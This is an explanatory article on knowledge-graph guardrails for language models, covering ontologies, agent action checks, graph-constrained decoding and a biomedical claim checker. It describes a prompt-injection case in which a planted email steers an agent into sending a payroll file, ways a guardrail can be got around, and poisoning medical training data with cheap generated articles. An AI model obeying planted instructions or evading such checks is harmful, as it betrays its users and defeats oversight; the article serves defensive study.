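# Knowledge-graph guardrails for AI systems and whether they can be reasoned around

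## What a knowledge-graph guardrail is

A knowledge-graph guardrail is a program that checks or limits what an AI system writes or does by comparing it with an explicit store of facts, categories and rules. These AI systems are mostly large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and then produce text a small piece at a time. Some work as agents, meaning that software connects the model to tools so it can send an email, query a database or make a payment for its user.

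Developers add guardrails because these systems still fail after training. A model can state a falsehood in fluent prose, which researchers call hallucination. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) reviews a formal proof that every computable language model will hallucinate on some questions, and infers that nobody should leave safety-critical decisions to a model without outside aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases or human control. The proof constructs a set of correct answers specifically to contradict the model, so it does not show how often errors occur in practice. People also cause failures deliberately, through jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its rules forbid. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, to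 redirect the agent from its user's task.

A guardrail sits outside the main model and checks, limits or changes its inputs, outputs or actions. In *SoK*, a survey of defences against jailbreaks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) list as an advantage that guardrails don't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Many guardrails are themselves trained models that score text as harmful or harmless. In a knowledge-graph guardrail, people instead write down or extract facts and prohibitions, and a program consults them. Anyone with access can read an entry, correct it, and trace a verdict back to it. Clever phrasing does not change a stored entry, but whether this makes the guardrail hard to get around depends on everything that connects the graph to the model.

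### Triples, graphs and ontologies

A knowledge graph is made of triples, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Santiago, capital of, Chile). Together, the triples form a graph that a program can search, with subjects and objects as points and relations as labelled arrows. In their tutorial *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) trace the modern use of the name to Google's announcement of its Knowledge Graph in 2012 and acknowledge that the definition "remains contentious". They define the term broadly, as a graph of data whose points represent things of interest and whose arrows represent relations between them. Public graphs such as Wikidata cover many fields, while companies keep private ones about their products, customers or risks.

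An ontology formally describes which kinds of things a graph contains, how they may be related and which rules hold among them. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks, in a 2026 article, compares the ontology to a blueprint and the knowledge graph to the same blueprint filled in with data. Usage varies, however, and *A Decade of Scholarly Research on Open Knowledge Graphs* (2023) treats both as databases of triples, separating them mainly by file format, size and breadth. Hogan and colleagues add that an ontology records a convention, which matters for anyone who relies on a verdict. For example, if an ontology defines an event as something with exactly one venue, the Olympics is not an event under that ontology.

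A small example shows how a program gets from triples to a verdict. The drugs and drug classes in it are invented.

- (Ardolin, treats, migraine)
- (Ardolin, is a kind of, zorinate)
- (Besperin, treats, gout)
- (Besperin, is a kind of, lumate)
- (zorinate, must not be combined with, lumate)
- (Patient 12, takes, Besperin)

A doctor asks an AI assistant what to give Patient 12 for a migraine, and the model proposes Ardolin. No triple connects Ardolin with Besperin, so a plain search for a clash between them finds nothing. Two rules close the gap:

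1. If *x* is a kind of *c*, *y* is a kind of *d*, and *c* must not be combined with *d*, then *x* must not be combined with *y*.
2. If a patient takes *y*, someone proposes *x* for that patient, and *x* must not be combined with *y*, then block the proposal.

With Ardolin as *x*, zorinate as *c*, Besperin as *y* and lumate as *d*, rule 1 yields the new triple (Ardolin, must not be combined with, Besperin). Rule 2 joins that triple to the patient's record and the model's proposal, and gives the verdict "block". One statement about two drug classes covers all their members, so nobody has to list every pair of drugs.

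The example also misses a case. If the patient already takes Ardolin and the model proposes Besperin, rule 2 needs the triple (Besperin, must not be combined with, Ardolin). Rule 1 derives only the reverse triple, so rule 2 does not fire and the proposal goes through. The standard fix in ontology languages is to declare the relation symmetric, but the designer has to remember to do this. Rule 2 also ties the patient, the old drug and the new drug together in a closed loop, and Hogan and colleagues point out that the usual features of ontology languages cannot derive a relation from a loop. Designers therefore often write such rules in a separate rule language that runs alongside the ontology.

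### General rules and facts about the case

Five of the six triples hold for any patient, and only the last concerns a particular person. Logicians separate these two kinds of content. General definitions and the relations among them go in the TBox (for "terminological"), and facts about particular individuals go in the ABox (for "assertional"). *Complexity Results and Practical Algorithms for Logics in Knowledge Representation* describes the ABox as a partial description of a specific situation. Which box a triple belongs in is partly a modelling choice. Here Ardolin is a class of medicine, so its triples belong in the TBox, but a designer who treated it as an individual would put them in the ABox.

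For a guardrail, the practical question is who can write to each box. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent guardrail whose TBox contains reusable statements about actions, such as which conditions an action requires and which it brings about. The developers freeze the TBox before deployment. The ABox covers one run of the agent. After a tool has run successfully, the software adds to the ABox the conditions that the TBox lists as effects of that action, along with any facts that the tool's structured output confirms. It adds nothing based on the model's own claims or on free text that the model has read.

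They illustrate this with an example in which a user asks an agent to send a payroll file to a colleague named Dora. An attacker has planted an email containing a false address for her and a forged claim that someone has already verified it. An agent without a guardrail may believe the claim and send the file. In SecureGARD, the TBox requires a verified recipient before a file is sent, and the email cannot supply that verification, so the software holds the call. A lookup in the contact list then returns Dora's real address, which conflicts with the one in the email, and the software forbids the original call.

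### What a missing fact means

No graph is complete, so a guardrail needs a policy for statements that its graph does not contain. It can treat them as false, which is the closed-world assumption, or as unknown, which is the open-world assumption. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) gives the example of a film graph with no link between Leonard Nimoy and *Star Wars*. The closed-world assumption implies that he did not appear in the film, while the open-world assumption leaves open whether he did. Hogan and colleagues describe a compromise, the local closed-world assumption, which treats chosen portions of a graph as complete. A tourist board, for example, might be sure that its graph lists every flight but much less sure that it lists every festival.

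A closed reading is cautious only if the graph lists what is permitted, because it then blocks anything unlisted. Suppose the doctor asks about Calutene, a drug that appears nowhere in the example. The graph lists prohibitions, so a closed reading makes "Calutene must not be combined with Besperin" false, and the software allows the proposal. If the graph listed permitted combinations instead, a closed reading would make "Calutene may be combined with Besperin" false, and the software would block the proposal. An open reading gives "unknown" in both cases, and the designer still has to choose whether an unknown passes, fails or goes to a person.

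SecureGARD combines these policies. Its starting TBox forbids any action that changes the state of the world unless the action traces back to the user's goal or to an approved revision of the plan, which is a closed reading of permission. If a condition for an otherwise permitted action is missing, SecureGARD delays the action, and the agent can look for the evidence in the meantime.

Designers can also require data to be complete. Hogan and colleagues distinguish between schemas that derive new facts and validating schemas, which test whether the data has a required form. A validating schema for prescriptions might require a named patient, a dose and a prescriber. If the dose is missing, a validator reports a violation, whereas an open-world reasoner would treat the dose as not yet known.

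### From text to verdict

Knowledge-graph guardrails vary in their parts, but most follow the same steps. Suppose the assistant has written, "She could start Ardolin tonight." The software first has to ground the sentence, which means translating it into the entities and relations of the graph. It has to link "She" to Patient 12, match "Ardolin" to the right entry, and treat "could start" as a proposal. Matching names can be hard in itself. Hogan and colleagues give the example of "Santiago", which might be a city in Chile, Cuba or Spain, or an indie rock band, and they warn that the heuristics for telling such cases apart are prone to error when the context gives little help.

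Tool calls are easier to ground than prose because they come with a function name and labelled arguments. But two tools with different names may do the same thing, and a rule written for only one won't cover the other. Xiong and colleagues deal with this by translating each call into a general class of action, along with its effects and each argument's role and source. If the translation is right, one rule about sending data outside can cover every tool that does so.

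After grounding, the guardrail either looks up a stored triple or uses inference, which also applies rules. Hogan and colleagues describe two ways of organising inference. A program can run all the rules in advance, repeating them until they produce nothing new, and store every conclusion. This keeps later searches simple but can make the graph unmanageably large. Alternatively, the program can leave the graph unchanged and expand the query, so that "Does Ardolin clash with Besperin?" becomes "Does Ardolin, or any class it belongs to, clash with Besperin, or any class Besperin belongs to?"

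The guardrail then returns a verdict. Wang and colleagues formalise the simplest version as a function that returns either "allow" or "block" for a piece of content. SecureGARD returns "ready", "waiting" or "forbidden", using "waiting" for the missing conditions described above. Rules of this sort always produce the same verdict for the same grounded action and the same facts, so much of the uncertainty lies in the grounding and in whether the graph is correct.

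In the last step, enforcement, other software withholds the answer, replaces it with a refusal or blocks the tool from running. This step is easy to overlook, but without it the verdict does not stop anything.

### Where the graph can act

Wang and colleagues sort guardrails by whether they work before a request reaches the model, while the model computes, or after it produces its output. For knowledge-graph guardrails, it is more useful to distinguish four places where they can work.

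One is text generation. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software can remove the candidates that cannot lead to anything in the graph. The model then cannot finish writing the name of a drug that is not in the graph.

A program can also add facts from the graph to the prompt, the text that the model receives. It retrieves the relevant triples (Patient 12 takes Besperin, and lumates clash with zorinates) and places them beside the doctor's question. Cossio describes the general technique, retrieval-augmented generation, as one of the most widely adopted remedies for hallucination, but notes that a model can still misinterpret the material it receives.

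A third place to apply a guardrail is the finished answer. Cossio's "factual filters" compare the claims in a completed text with a trusted source such as Wikidata, and flag or correct the ones that conflict. For example, a filter could catch the statement that Paris is the capital of Germany. If a check fails or its result is uncertain, a fallback rule can make the system refuse, ask the user for clarification or pass the matter to a person.

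Finally, a guardrail can apply the graph to a proposed action, after the agent decides to use a tool and before the tool runs, as SecureGARD does. This position matters because an agent can do damage without writing anything objectionable. For example, it could attach the payroll file to a polite email whose text is harmless.

### Binding and advisory guardrails

The same graph can support a binding or an advisory guardrail. With a binding guardrail, software enforces the verdict whatever the main model concludes. An advisory guardrail gives the model information and leaves the decision to it. Putting triples in a prompt is advisory, while removing candidate words is binding because the model cannot write a word that the software has ruled out. A check on a finished answer is binding if a failed answer never reaches the user, and advisory if the model gets the objection back and may keep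 its answer.

The Thoughtworks article uses this distinction to dispute a common sales argument for ontologies. Its example is a haulage rule that a driver may not take an international route without a particular customs clearance. The article argues that writing this rule into an ontology tells an agent what the business permits, which can inform a guardrail but enforces nothing. The rule binds only when a deterministic program checks it and follows the result, and the operator can show that the check took place. The article adds that many operational rules belong in a policy engine, a program dedicated to evaluating permissions, and don't need a formal ontology.

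In *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, a September 2026 interview with Help Net Security, Ariel Assaraf said that "a hard guardrail is one the model cannot reason around." Assaraf is chief executive of Coralogix, a vendor whose team builds guardrails for agents, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, and the interview contains no test figures to support it. His team places a checkpoint between the agent and its tools, which compares each proposed action with the agent's identity, the target, the sensitivity of the data and the current authorisation. The agent never receives unrestricted credentials, so it cannot carry out a forbidden action even if it concludes that the action is justified.

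None of this requires a knowledge graph, and a graph does not by itself make a guardrail hard. A graph can give such a checkpoint the facts it needs to make a decision, such as that two tools do the same thing, that one drug belongs to a class that clashes with another, or that a condition remains unmet.

### Classifier guardrails

The main alternative is the classifier guardrail, a trained model that scores text as allowed or harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one such system at the AI company Anthropic. The developers write rules about what counts as harmful in a field such as chemical weapons, generate artificial examples from those rules, label them, and train a model to tell the harmful from the harmless. The classifier gives each conversation a score, and software blocks those above a threshold the developers choose. For one version,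 they set it so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The simplest classifiers in the paper, linear probes, use the main model's internal activity to compute *p* = σ(*W*ᵀψ + *b*), where ψ is a list of numbers describing that activity, *W* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. A classifier can react to a phrasing that nobody listed in advance, but its standard of harm is spread across learned numbers, so nobody can look up the entry behind a particular refusal.

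### How researchers measure guardrails

The usual measure of security is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Wang and colleagues also report the share of attacks that get past the guardrail, because the main model may still refuse them. If the guardrail lets through 30 of 200 jailbreak attempts and the model refuses 18 of those, then 15% passed the guardrail but the attack success rate is 6%. Readers comparing two papers need to know which figure each one reports.

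A guardrail that blocked everything would score a perfect zero, so researchers also report the false-alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable inputs, answers or actions that the guardrail flags. Tests of agents often measure the share of legitimate tasks completed as well. For example, Xiong and colleagues used a set of tasks called AgentDyn to test CaMeL, a rival defence that controls how untrusted data may flow through an agent's work. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed none of the tasks.

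Attack success rates also depend heavily on who is attacking. Many tests replay a fixed collection of known attacks. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence under test, are much closer to what a deployed system faces, since, as Cunningham and colleagues observe, adversaries typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work. A low success rate for known attacks shows that the guardrail stops those attacks, but not how well it would stop someone who has studied it.

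### What "reasoned around" can mean

Assaraf's definition concerns the model's own reasoning, and a binding check does take the final decision away from the model. But there are several ways around a guardrail. Someone can persuade the model to ignore an advisory guardrail, or word a request so that grounding fails and the program never reaches the relevant entry. An agent can reach a forbidden outcome through a series of steps that the rules permit individually, which Assaraf's team includes in its tests. An attacker who can corrupt the graph doesn't need to get past the check, because the software will enforce whatever facts the attacker has put there.

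## Restricting what a model can write to paths in a graph

A graph can first restrict a language model while the model is writing, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Constrained decoding rules out some tokens before the software picks one. Graph-constrained decoding rules out tokens that would not continue any path in the graph.

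The software has to look up the permitted tokens quickly, so it stores the valid paths in a prefix tree, or trie. Paths that begin with the same tokens share a branch and split where they differ. The tokens written so far lead to one point in the tree, and the branches leaving that point are the only permitted continuations. If *q* is the prompt, *s* is the part of the path already written and *A*(*s*) is the set of tokens that continue *s* in the tree, the constrained probability of a token *t* is

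*P*c(*t* | *q*, *s*) = *P*(*t* | *q*, *s*) / *Z* if *t* is in *A*(*s*), and 0 otherwise.

Here *P* is the model's own probability, and *Z* is the sum of *P* over the permitted tokens, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. In practice, developers set the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity before the softmax step, which has the same effect.

### A three-triple example

This illustration uses three of the invented triples from the drug example: (Ardolin, treats, migraine), (Ardolin, is a kind of, zorinate) and (Besperin, treats, gout). For simplicity, each drug, relation and illness is a single token. A user asks what Ardolin treats, and the model has learned in training the false association that Ardolin treats gout. The probabilities below are also invented.

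| Path so far | Model's own probabilities | Tokens in the tree | Probabilities after the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Ardolin 0.60, The 0.30, Besperin 0.02 | Ardolin, Besperin | Ardolin 0.97, Besperin 0.03 |
| Ardolin | cures 0.50, treats 0.30, is a kind of 0.10 | treats, is a kind of | treats 0.75, is a kind of 0.25 |
| Ardolin treats | gout 0.60, headaches 0.30, migraine 0.05 | migraine | migraine 1.00 |

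After "migraine", the tree contains only a marker that ends the path. "Gout" appears in the tree only after "Besperin treats", so the software blocks it here. A plain list of approved words would have allowed it.

The last row also shows a drawback of the constraint, which raised the probability of "migraine" from the model's 5% to 100% because nothing else was available. A reader of the finished path cannot tell whether the model favoured it or had no alternative. If the software had picked Besperin at the first step, the model would have then written "Besperin treats gout", which is in the graph but does not answer the question.

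### Graph-constrained Reasoning

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a full question-answering system, GCR, first released in October 2024. For each question, the software finds the entities mentioned in the question in the graph and follows the arrows outward for up to two steps, or hops. It writes each path as a line of text, such as Alice → married to → Bob → father of → Charlie, splits the line into tokens and stores them in a prefix tree called a KG-Trie. This takes about 0.28 seconds per question, and a two-hop tree occupies about half a megabyte. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of hops. Accuracy peaked at two hops, which the researchers attribute to the noise that longer paths introduce.

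GCR then divides the work between two models. The smaller is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers trained further on about 210,000 examples, each pairing a question with a path and an answer. It writes a path under the constraint, then adds a provisional answer in free text without it. The software passes the ten most probable pairs of path and answer to a larger general model, which was ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini in the main tests. This model writes the final answer without the constraint, so the paths inform the answer but do not restrict it.

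The researchers tested GCR on WebQSP and CWQ, two sets of factual questions about Freebase, a large public graph. Their main measure, Hit, counts a question as correct if at least one right answer appears in the output. With ChatGPT as the larger model, GCR scored 92.6% on WebQSP and 72.7% on CWQ, compared with 59.3% and 34.7% for ChatGPT alone. ChatGPT reached 83.5% on WebQSP without the graph when it answered each question several times and the software took the most consistent answer, so part of that gap does not come from the graph. The best earlier system that used a graph scored 90.7%. On F1, which also penalises missing and surplus answers, GCR scored 73.2 on WebQSP and 60.9 on CWQ.

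Much of GCR's accuracy comes from the small model's training. Without that training, the same Llama model's Hit score on WebQSP fell from 92.7% to 28.3%, even with the KG-Trie attached. A trained model with only half a billion parameters scored 87.5%. All of these models wrote only valid paths, but the untrained one chose them so badly that ChatGPT did worse with them than with no graph. The prompts in those two ChatGPT tests differed, however.

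### What "zero hallucination" measures

Luo and colleagues claim that GCR reasons with "zero reasoning hallucination", which they define as generating only paths that exist in the graph. To test this, they counted how many of GCR's correct answers came with a path found in the graph, and the share was 100% on both sets of questions. This mainly confirms that the code works, since the software cannot complete a path that is missing from the tree. The count also leaves out the roughly one quarter of CWQ questions for which GCR gave no correct answer, even though the paths behind those failures were valid too.

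When the researchers removed the constraint, the share of correct answers on CWQ that had a real path dropped to 48.1%, while the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed. On WebQSP, both fell. In one case, the unconstrained model correctly said that the American footballer JaMarcus Russell comes from Mobile, Alabama, but cited a path giving his birthplace as Tampa. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, conclude from the CWQ result that having a real path and having a right answer are different properties. The constraint is still useful to an auditor, who can look up each step in the path.

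Even a real path that ends at the right answer can be the wrong reasoning. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) gives the example of a question about the canonisation status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. The correct path runs from Gregory to his child, to his grandchild, and on to "saint". Gregory was also a saint, so a one-step path from him to "saint" gives the right answer without passing through the grandchild. By Luo and colleagues' measure, that path would count as faithful. GCR's training may encourage such shortcuts, because its example paths are the shortest between the entities in the question and the answer. For questions that need four hops, Cattaneo and colleagues found that only 13% of the triples on the shortest paths belonged to the correct reasoning.

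### Switching the constraint on and off

*Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), published in the same month as the first version of GCR, applies the constraint one triple at a time. Its method, DoG, uses a single model with no additional training, and the prompt contains both the question and a small graph. The software turns the constraint on when the model writes a marker that opens a triple, and turns it off when the triple is complete. The model can then comment in ordinary prose before it opens another triple or finishes.

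The tree also grows as the model completes triples. At first it holds only triples that contain an entity from the question. In one example, that entity is the film *Blue Hawaii*, and after its name the tree permits two relations, one to the film's actors and one to its locations. The model picks the location and completes the triple with "Hawaii", and the software then adds the other triples that contain Hawaii. Li and colleagues call the result a well-formed chain, meaning that every triple exists in the graph and contains an entity from the question or an earlier triple.

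An experiment isolated the effect of the constraint by giving three models the same prompt with and without it. It used 4,843 questions that each need at least two hops and have known correct triples. The constraint cut the share of triples that broke the conditions for a well-formed chain from 11–20% to zero. The match with the correct triples improved less, from F1 scores of 66–76 to 69–80, and accuracy on the full set of such questions rose by two to three percentage points. Even with the constraint, the models often picked a well-formed triple that was not the one they needed.

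### Follow-up work and where the method stands

GCR and DoG both build a small tree for each question. *ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) instead puts 800 million Wikidata facts into one permanent tree, which takes up 95 gigabytes on disk. To look up a fact, the model writes a command, and the constraint then applies until it has written the fact. The lookups added only 1.3% to the time taken to generate 4,000 tokens, so the size of the graph is no longer an obvious obstacle.

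ReFactX had mixed effects on accuracy. Pozzi and colleagues told the model to reply "I don't know" if it found no supporting facts, and they used a language model to grade the answers. They reported accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision, the share of the answers given that were correct. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ReFactX raised accuracy from 56.5% to 81.0% on a set of questions that mostly involve comparisons or several hops. On WebQSP, precision rose from 82.1% to 85.2%, but accuracy fell from 80.5% to 63.5% because the model often gave no answer to questions it could have answered from memory. That trade-off might be acceptable for a system that should not answer without evidence.

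The hardest test used questions about a European central bank's private graph of company ownership and control, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. No model's precision exceeded 51.3%, meaning that roughly half of the answers were wrong, even though every fact the models retrieved was in the graph. Two larger models got fewer than 10% of the counting questions right, since counting requires a model to list every relevant fact and recognise when the list is complete. Another limit is that a model writes from left to right, so it can use a stored fact only if the fact begins with something it already has. With (*Slumdog Millionaire*, director, Danny Boyle), it can get from the film to the director, but it can't get from the director to his films unless the tree also holds the reversed fact.

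Cattaneo and colleagues ran an independent comparison that puts GCR in a less flattering position than its own benchmarks do. They had reason to doubt the older question sets, citing an estimate that only 30% to 60% of the questions in WebQSP, CWQ and similar collections are factually correct. On their new set of 1,622 test questions, with GPT-5-mini writing the final answer for every system, they obtained these scores:

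| System | How it uses the graph | Questions with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | Not at all | 31.4% |
| GCR | Writes paths under the constraint | 56.6% |
| RoG, GCR's predecessor | Predicts chains of relations, then retrieves matching paths | 67.5% |
| SubgraphRAG | Scores individual triples and puts the top 200 in the prompt | 78.2% |

Cattaneo and colleagues kept GCR's default limit of two hops because longer paths took too much computation, which put it at a disadvantage. But GCR also trailed RoG on some questions that need only two hops. GCR retrieved 41% of the triples needed, and 27% of those it retrieved were relevant. SubgraphRAG retrieved 79% of the needed triples, and GPT-5-mini could still use the results even though almost 99% of the retrieved triples were irrelevant. On this test, using the graph only as advice gave more accurate answers than restricting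 the model to paths in it. However, GCR held up better than RoG on relations absent from the training questions, which Cattaneo and colleagues attribute to the constraint.

By 2026 the technique had spread to tasks where the whole output is one item from a fixed list. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) reports that a trie made every output valid and gave the best accuracy in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, while unconstrained models reached 95% validity in only eight. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) addresses the slowness of simple tries on AI chips in systems that retrieve items by generating their identifiers. *To Know is to Construct* (2026) applies a trie to an agent's memory and adds branches as the agent meets new concepts. Liu and colleagues review graph-based successors, including one that restricts paths to types and relations that fit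 an ontology and another that attaches statistical guarantees to sets of paths. They stress that none of these checks shows whether a path matches the intended question.

### Where the guarantee ends

Luo and colleagues report a case in which GCR followed a valid path to a wrong answer. Asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, it went from Bligh through a government post to Queensland. This path accurately described her political career but did not help answer the question. The correct answer was the district of South Brisbane.

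In another case, the question was who plays Ken Barlow in the television series *Coronation Street*. The graph did not contain the actor, and GCR answered "Ken Barlow". A prefix tree imposes a closed-world reading of the graph within the constrained span, since the model cannot write a true fact that the graph lacks. It also cannot write "unknown" unless the designer adds a branch for it. *Decoding on Graphs* offers little evidence on this problem, because Li and colleagues removed questions whose graph lacked the right answer after noticing that models tended to answer them from memory.

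A model restricted to paths in a graph repeats the graph's errors. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) points out that a claim can have support in a noisy graph and still be false. The constraint can even make a model's answer worse. If the graph wrongly stated that Ardolin treats gout, whether by mistake or because an attacker had corrupted the entry, a model that had learned the correct fact in training would have to write the false claim instead.

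The constraint also covers only part of the text. It does not apply to GCR's provisional and final answers or to DoG's commentary between triples. A model could write "Ardolin treats migraine" under the constraint and then, in unconstrained text, advise a patient on Besperin to take Ardolin.

### Persuasion and harmful text

Inside the constrained span, the model cannot be persuaded to write a path that is missing from the tree. In the formula above, the user's words are part of *q*, which affects only the model's probabilities, *P*. The software works out the permitted tokens, *A*(*s*), from the tree and the path so far. Even if a jailbreak raised the model's probability for a forbidden token to 99.9%, the constraint would still set it to zero. The model cannot lift the constraint by reasoning that the rule shouldn't apply, so this part of the system meets Assaraf's definition of a hard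 guardrail.

A persuasive user can still influence which of the permitted paths the model chooses. In GCR, the wording of the question also determines which entities the software starts from, and so which paths go into the tree. In DoG and ReFactX, the model itself opens the constrained span, so if a prompt leads it to skip this step, it can write without the constraint.

Restricting a model to graph paths does not protect against harmful content in open-ended text. Tests of the three systems measured factual question answering, not resistance to jailbreaks. A path in the graph is not necessarily safe to disclose, since a chemistry graph can contain dangerous facts. Constraining the entire output would also control the text around the constrained span, but the system could then only repeat entries from its graph. It could not explain a diagnosis or draft a letter, and nobody can build a tree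 that lists every harmless sentence. To control free prose, a developer needs another check, such as comparing the finished answer with the graph.

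## Checking medical answers against a biomedical graph

After a model writes an answer in ordinary prose, software can break the answer into triples and look each one up in a graph. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this design on medical text in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They mainly studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false text where AI developers are likely to collect training data, and they proposed the graph check as a way to catch the resulting errors.

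### Poisoned medical models

The team worked with The Pile, a popular collection of training text, and used GPT-3.5 to write false medical articles. The smallest attack that had a significant effect replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with vaccine misinformation. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper's finding that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, using 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. According to TechSpot, more than 7% of the model's answers at this level of poisoning contained incorrect information.

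The poisoned models still did about as well as uncorrupted ones on five standard medical benchmarks, which consist of exam questions and questions about research abstracts. A developer who relied on those scores would not have noticed the attack.

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes three common remedies that Alber and colleagues also tried. They told the model to follow evidence-based medicine, gave it relevant abstracts from PubMed (a database of biomedical papers), and further trained a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful answers. But the models had only 4 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that the remedies might work better on models that have been.

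### How the check works

The version in the main experiments takes a passage through five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the passage and lists its medical claims as triples. Its instructions tell it to leave out vague relationships and general terms such as "a medication".
2. An embedding model called MedCPT turns each subject, relation and object into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for terms of similar meaning. The software compares these lists to find the closest entries in the graph, so "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, the software discards the looser ones.
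3. The software looks up the matched triple. If the graph contains it, the claim counts as true. Otherwise it counts as false.
4. A separate language tool looks for negations in the original claim and reverses the verdict if it finds one.
5. If the software cannot verify the claims, it marks the passage as potential misinformation, as Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) explains.

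The fourth step is necessary because a biomedical graph contains almost no negative statements. For example, the sentence "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" (a stroke caused by bleeding) is true. Its closest match is the positive triple (aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke), which is not in the graph, so the lookup returns "false". Reversing that result gives the right answer.

The graph was a reduced version of BIOS, which an algorithm had compiled from papers and abstracts in PubMed. Alber and colleagues removed its synonyms and relied on the embedding model to recognise them instead. This left 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples.

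NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, describes the check as nearly real-time, independent of the model it screens and easy to run on consumer hardware. That description fits the graph lookup, but the tested version also sent every passage to GPT-4, which can misread a sentence or omit a claim. If GPT-4 omits a dangerous claim as too vague, the software never checks it against the graph.

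### What the 91.9% measures

Hackaday reports that the test covered 1,000 passages. Alber and colleagues manually reviewed hundreds of passages from poisoned and uncorrupted models to judge how harmful the models were.

The check flagged 91.9% of the harmful passages, a share that researchers call recall. Its precision, the share of flags that were right, was 80.3%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857, or 85.7%.

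None of these three figures reveals how often the check flagged a harmless passage. But the supplement also gives its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, as 78.1%, and the false-alarm rate follows from that. Let *h* be the share of test passages that were harmful. The check missed 8.1% of them, or 0.081*h* of all passages. A precision of 80.3% means that false alarms made up another 0.919*h* × (1/0.803 − 1), or about 0.225*h*. Together these errors account for the 21.9% of verdicts that were wrong, so *h* is about 0.715. For 1,000 passages, that gives roughly these counts:

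| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages | 657 | 58 | 715 |
| Harmless passages | 161 | 124 | 285 |

The check therefore flagged about 56% of the harmless passages. Rounding in the published figures could change this estimate by only about a percentage point. The supplement's results for another graph and two other embedding models also imply that 71% to 72% of the passages were harmful.

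A high F1 was easy to reach because so many of the test passages were harmful. A program that flagged every passage would have had 100% recall, 71.5% precision and an F1 of 83.4%, only about two points below the check's score.

### When harmful answers are rare

In ordinary use, a much smaller share of answers should be harmful, and precision falls as that share falls. If *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

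*rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*)).

This table applies the formula to 10,000 answers, keeping recall at 91.9% and the false-alarm rate at about 56%:

| Share of answers that are harmful | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.5% (as in the test) | 6,570 | 1,610 | 80% |
| 50% | 4,600 | 2,820 | 62% |
| 7% | 640 | 5,250 | 11% |
| 1% | 92 | 5,590 | 1.6% |

The 7% row is close to TechSpot's figure for the model with 0.001% poisoning, although incorrect answers are not always harmful. If 1% of answers were harmful, a human reviewer would have to read 57% of answers and would find one harmful answer for every 62 flags. The absence of a flag would be more informative than a flag, since only about 8 of the 4,320 unflagged answers would be harmful. These projections assume that the error rates stay the same outside the test, which nobody has shown.

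The supplement also reports a better result, in a row labelled "Manual", apparently for triples that people had extracted by hand. Its precision of 80.9%, recall of 93.0% and accuracy of 85.5% are consistent with a test set in which half the passages were harmful and a false-alarm rate of about 22%. At that rate, if 1% of answers were harmful, only about 4% of flags would be correct. The F1 scores are close, at 86.5% for "Manual" and 85.7% for the automatic version, even though the false-alarm rate for "Manual" is less than half that of the automatic version. The two test sets contained different proportions of harmful passages, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from better extraction.

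### True claims that fail

The third step is a closed-world reading, because the software treats a missing triple as false. A second experiment shows how this can raise recall for the wrong reason. Alber and colleagues ran the check with the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US National Institutes of Health resource that links equivalent terms from more than 200 medical vocabularies. They found that it contained few relationships apart from synonyms and captured only about 11% of true, harmless ones. It had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it.

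With this poorer graph, recall rose from 91.9% to 94.5%, but precision dropped to 72.1%. The same calculation as before gives a false-alarm rate of about 92%. An empty graph would reject every claim that GPT-4 extracted as a positive statement, whether harmful or true.

At the opposite extreme, Alber and colleagues ran a simulation with 100,000 triples. They took the true triples directly from the graph and made false ones by shuffling the parts of true ones into combinations that the graph did not contain. F1 reached 99.3%. The matching software works almost perfectly if the graph contains every true claim and nobody has to extract the claims from prose, but real passages meet neither condition.

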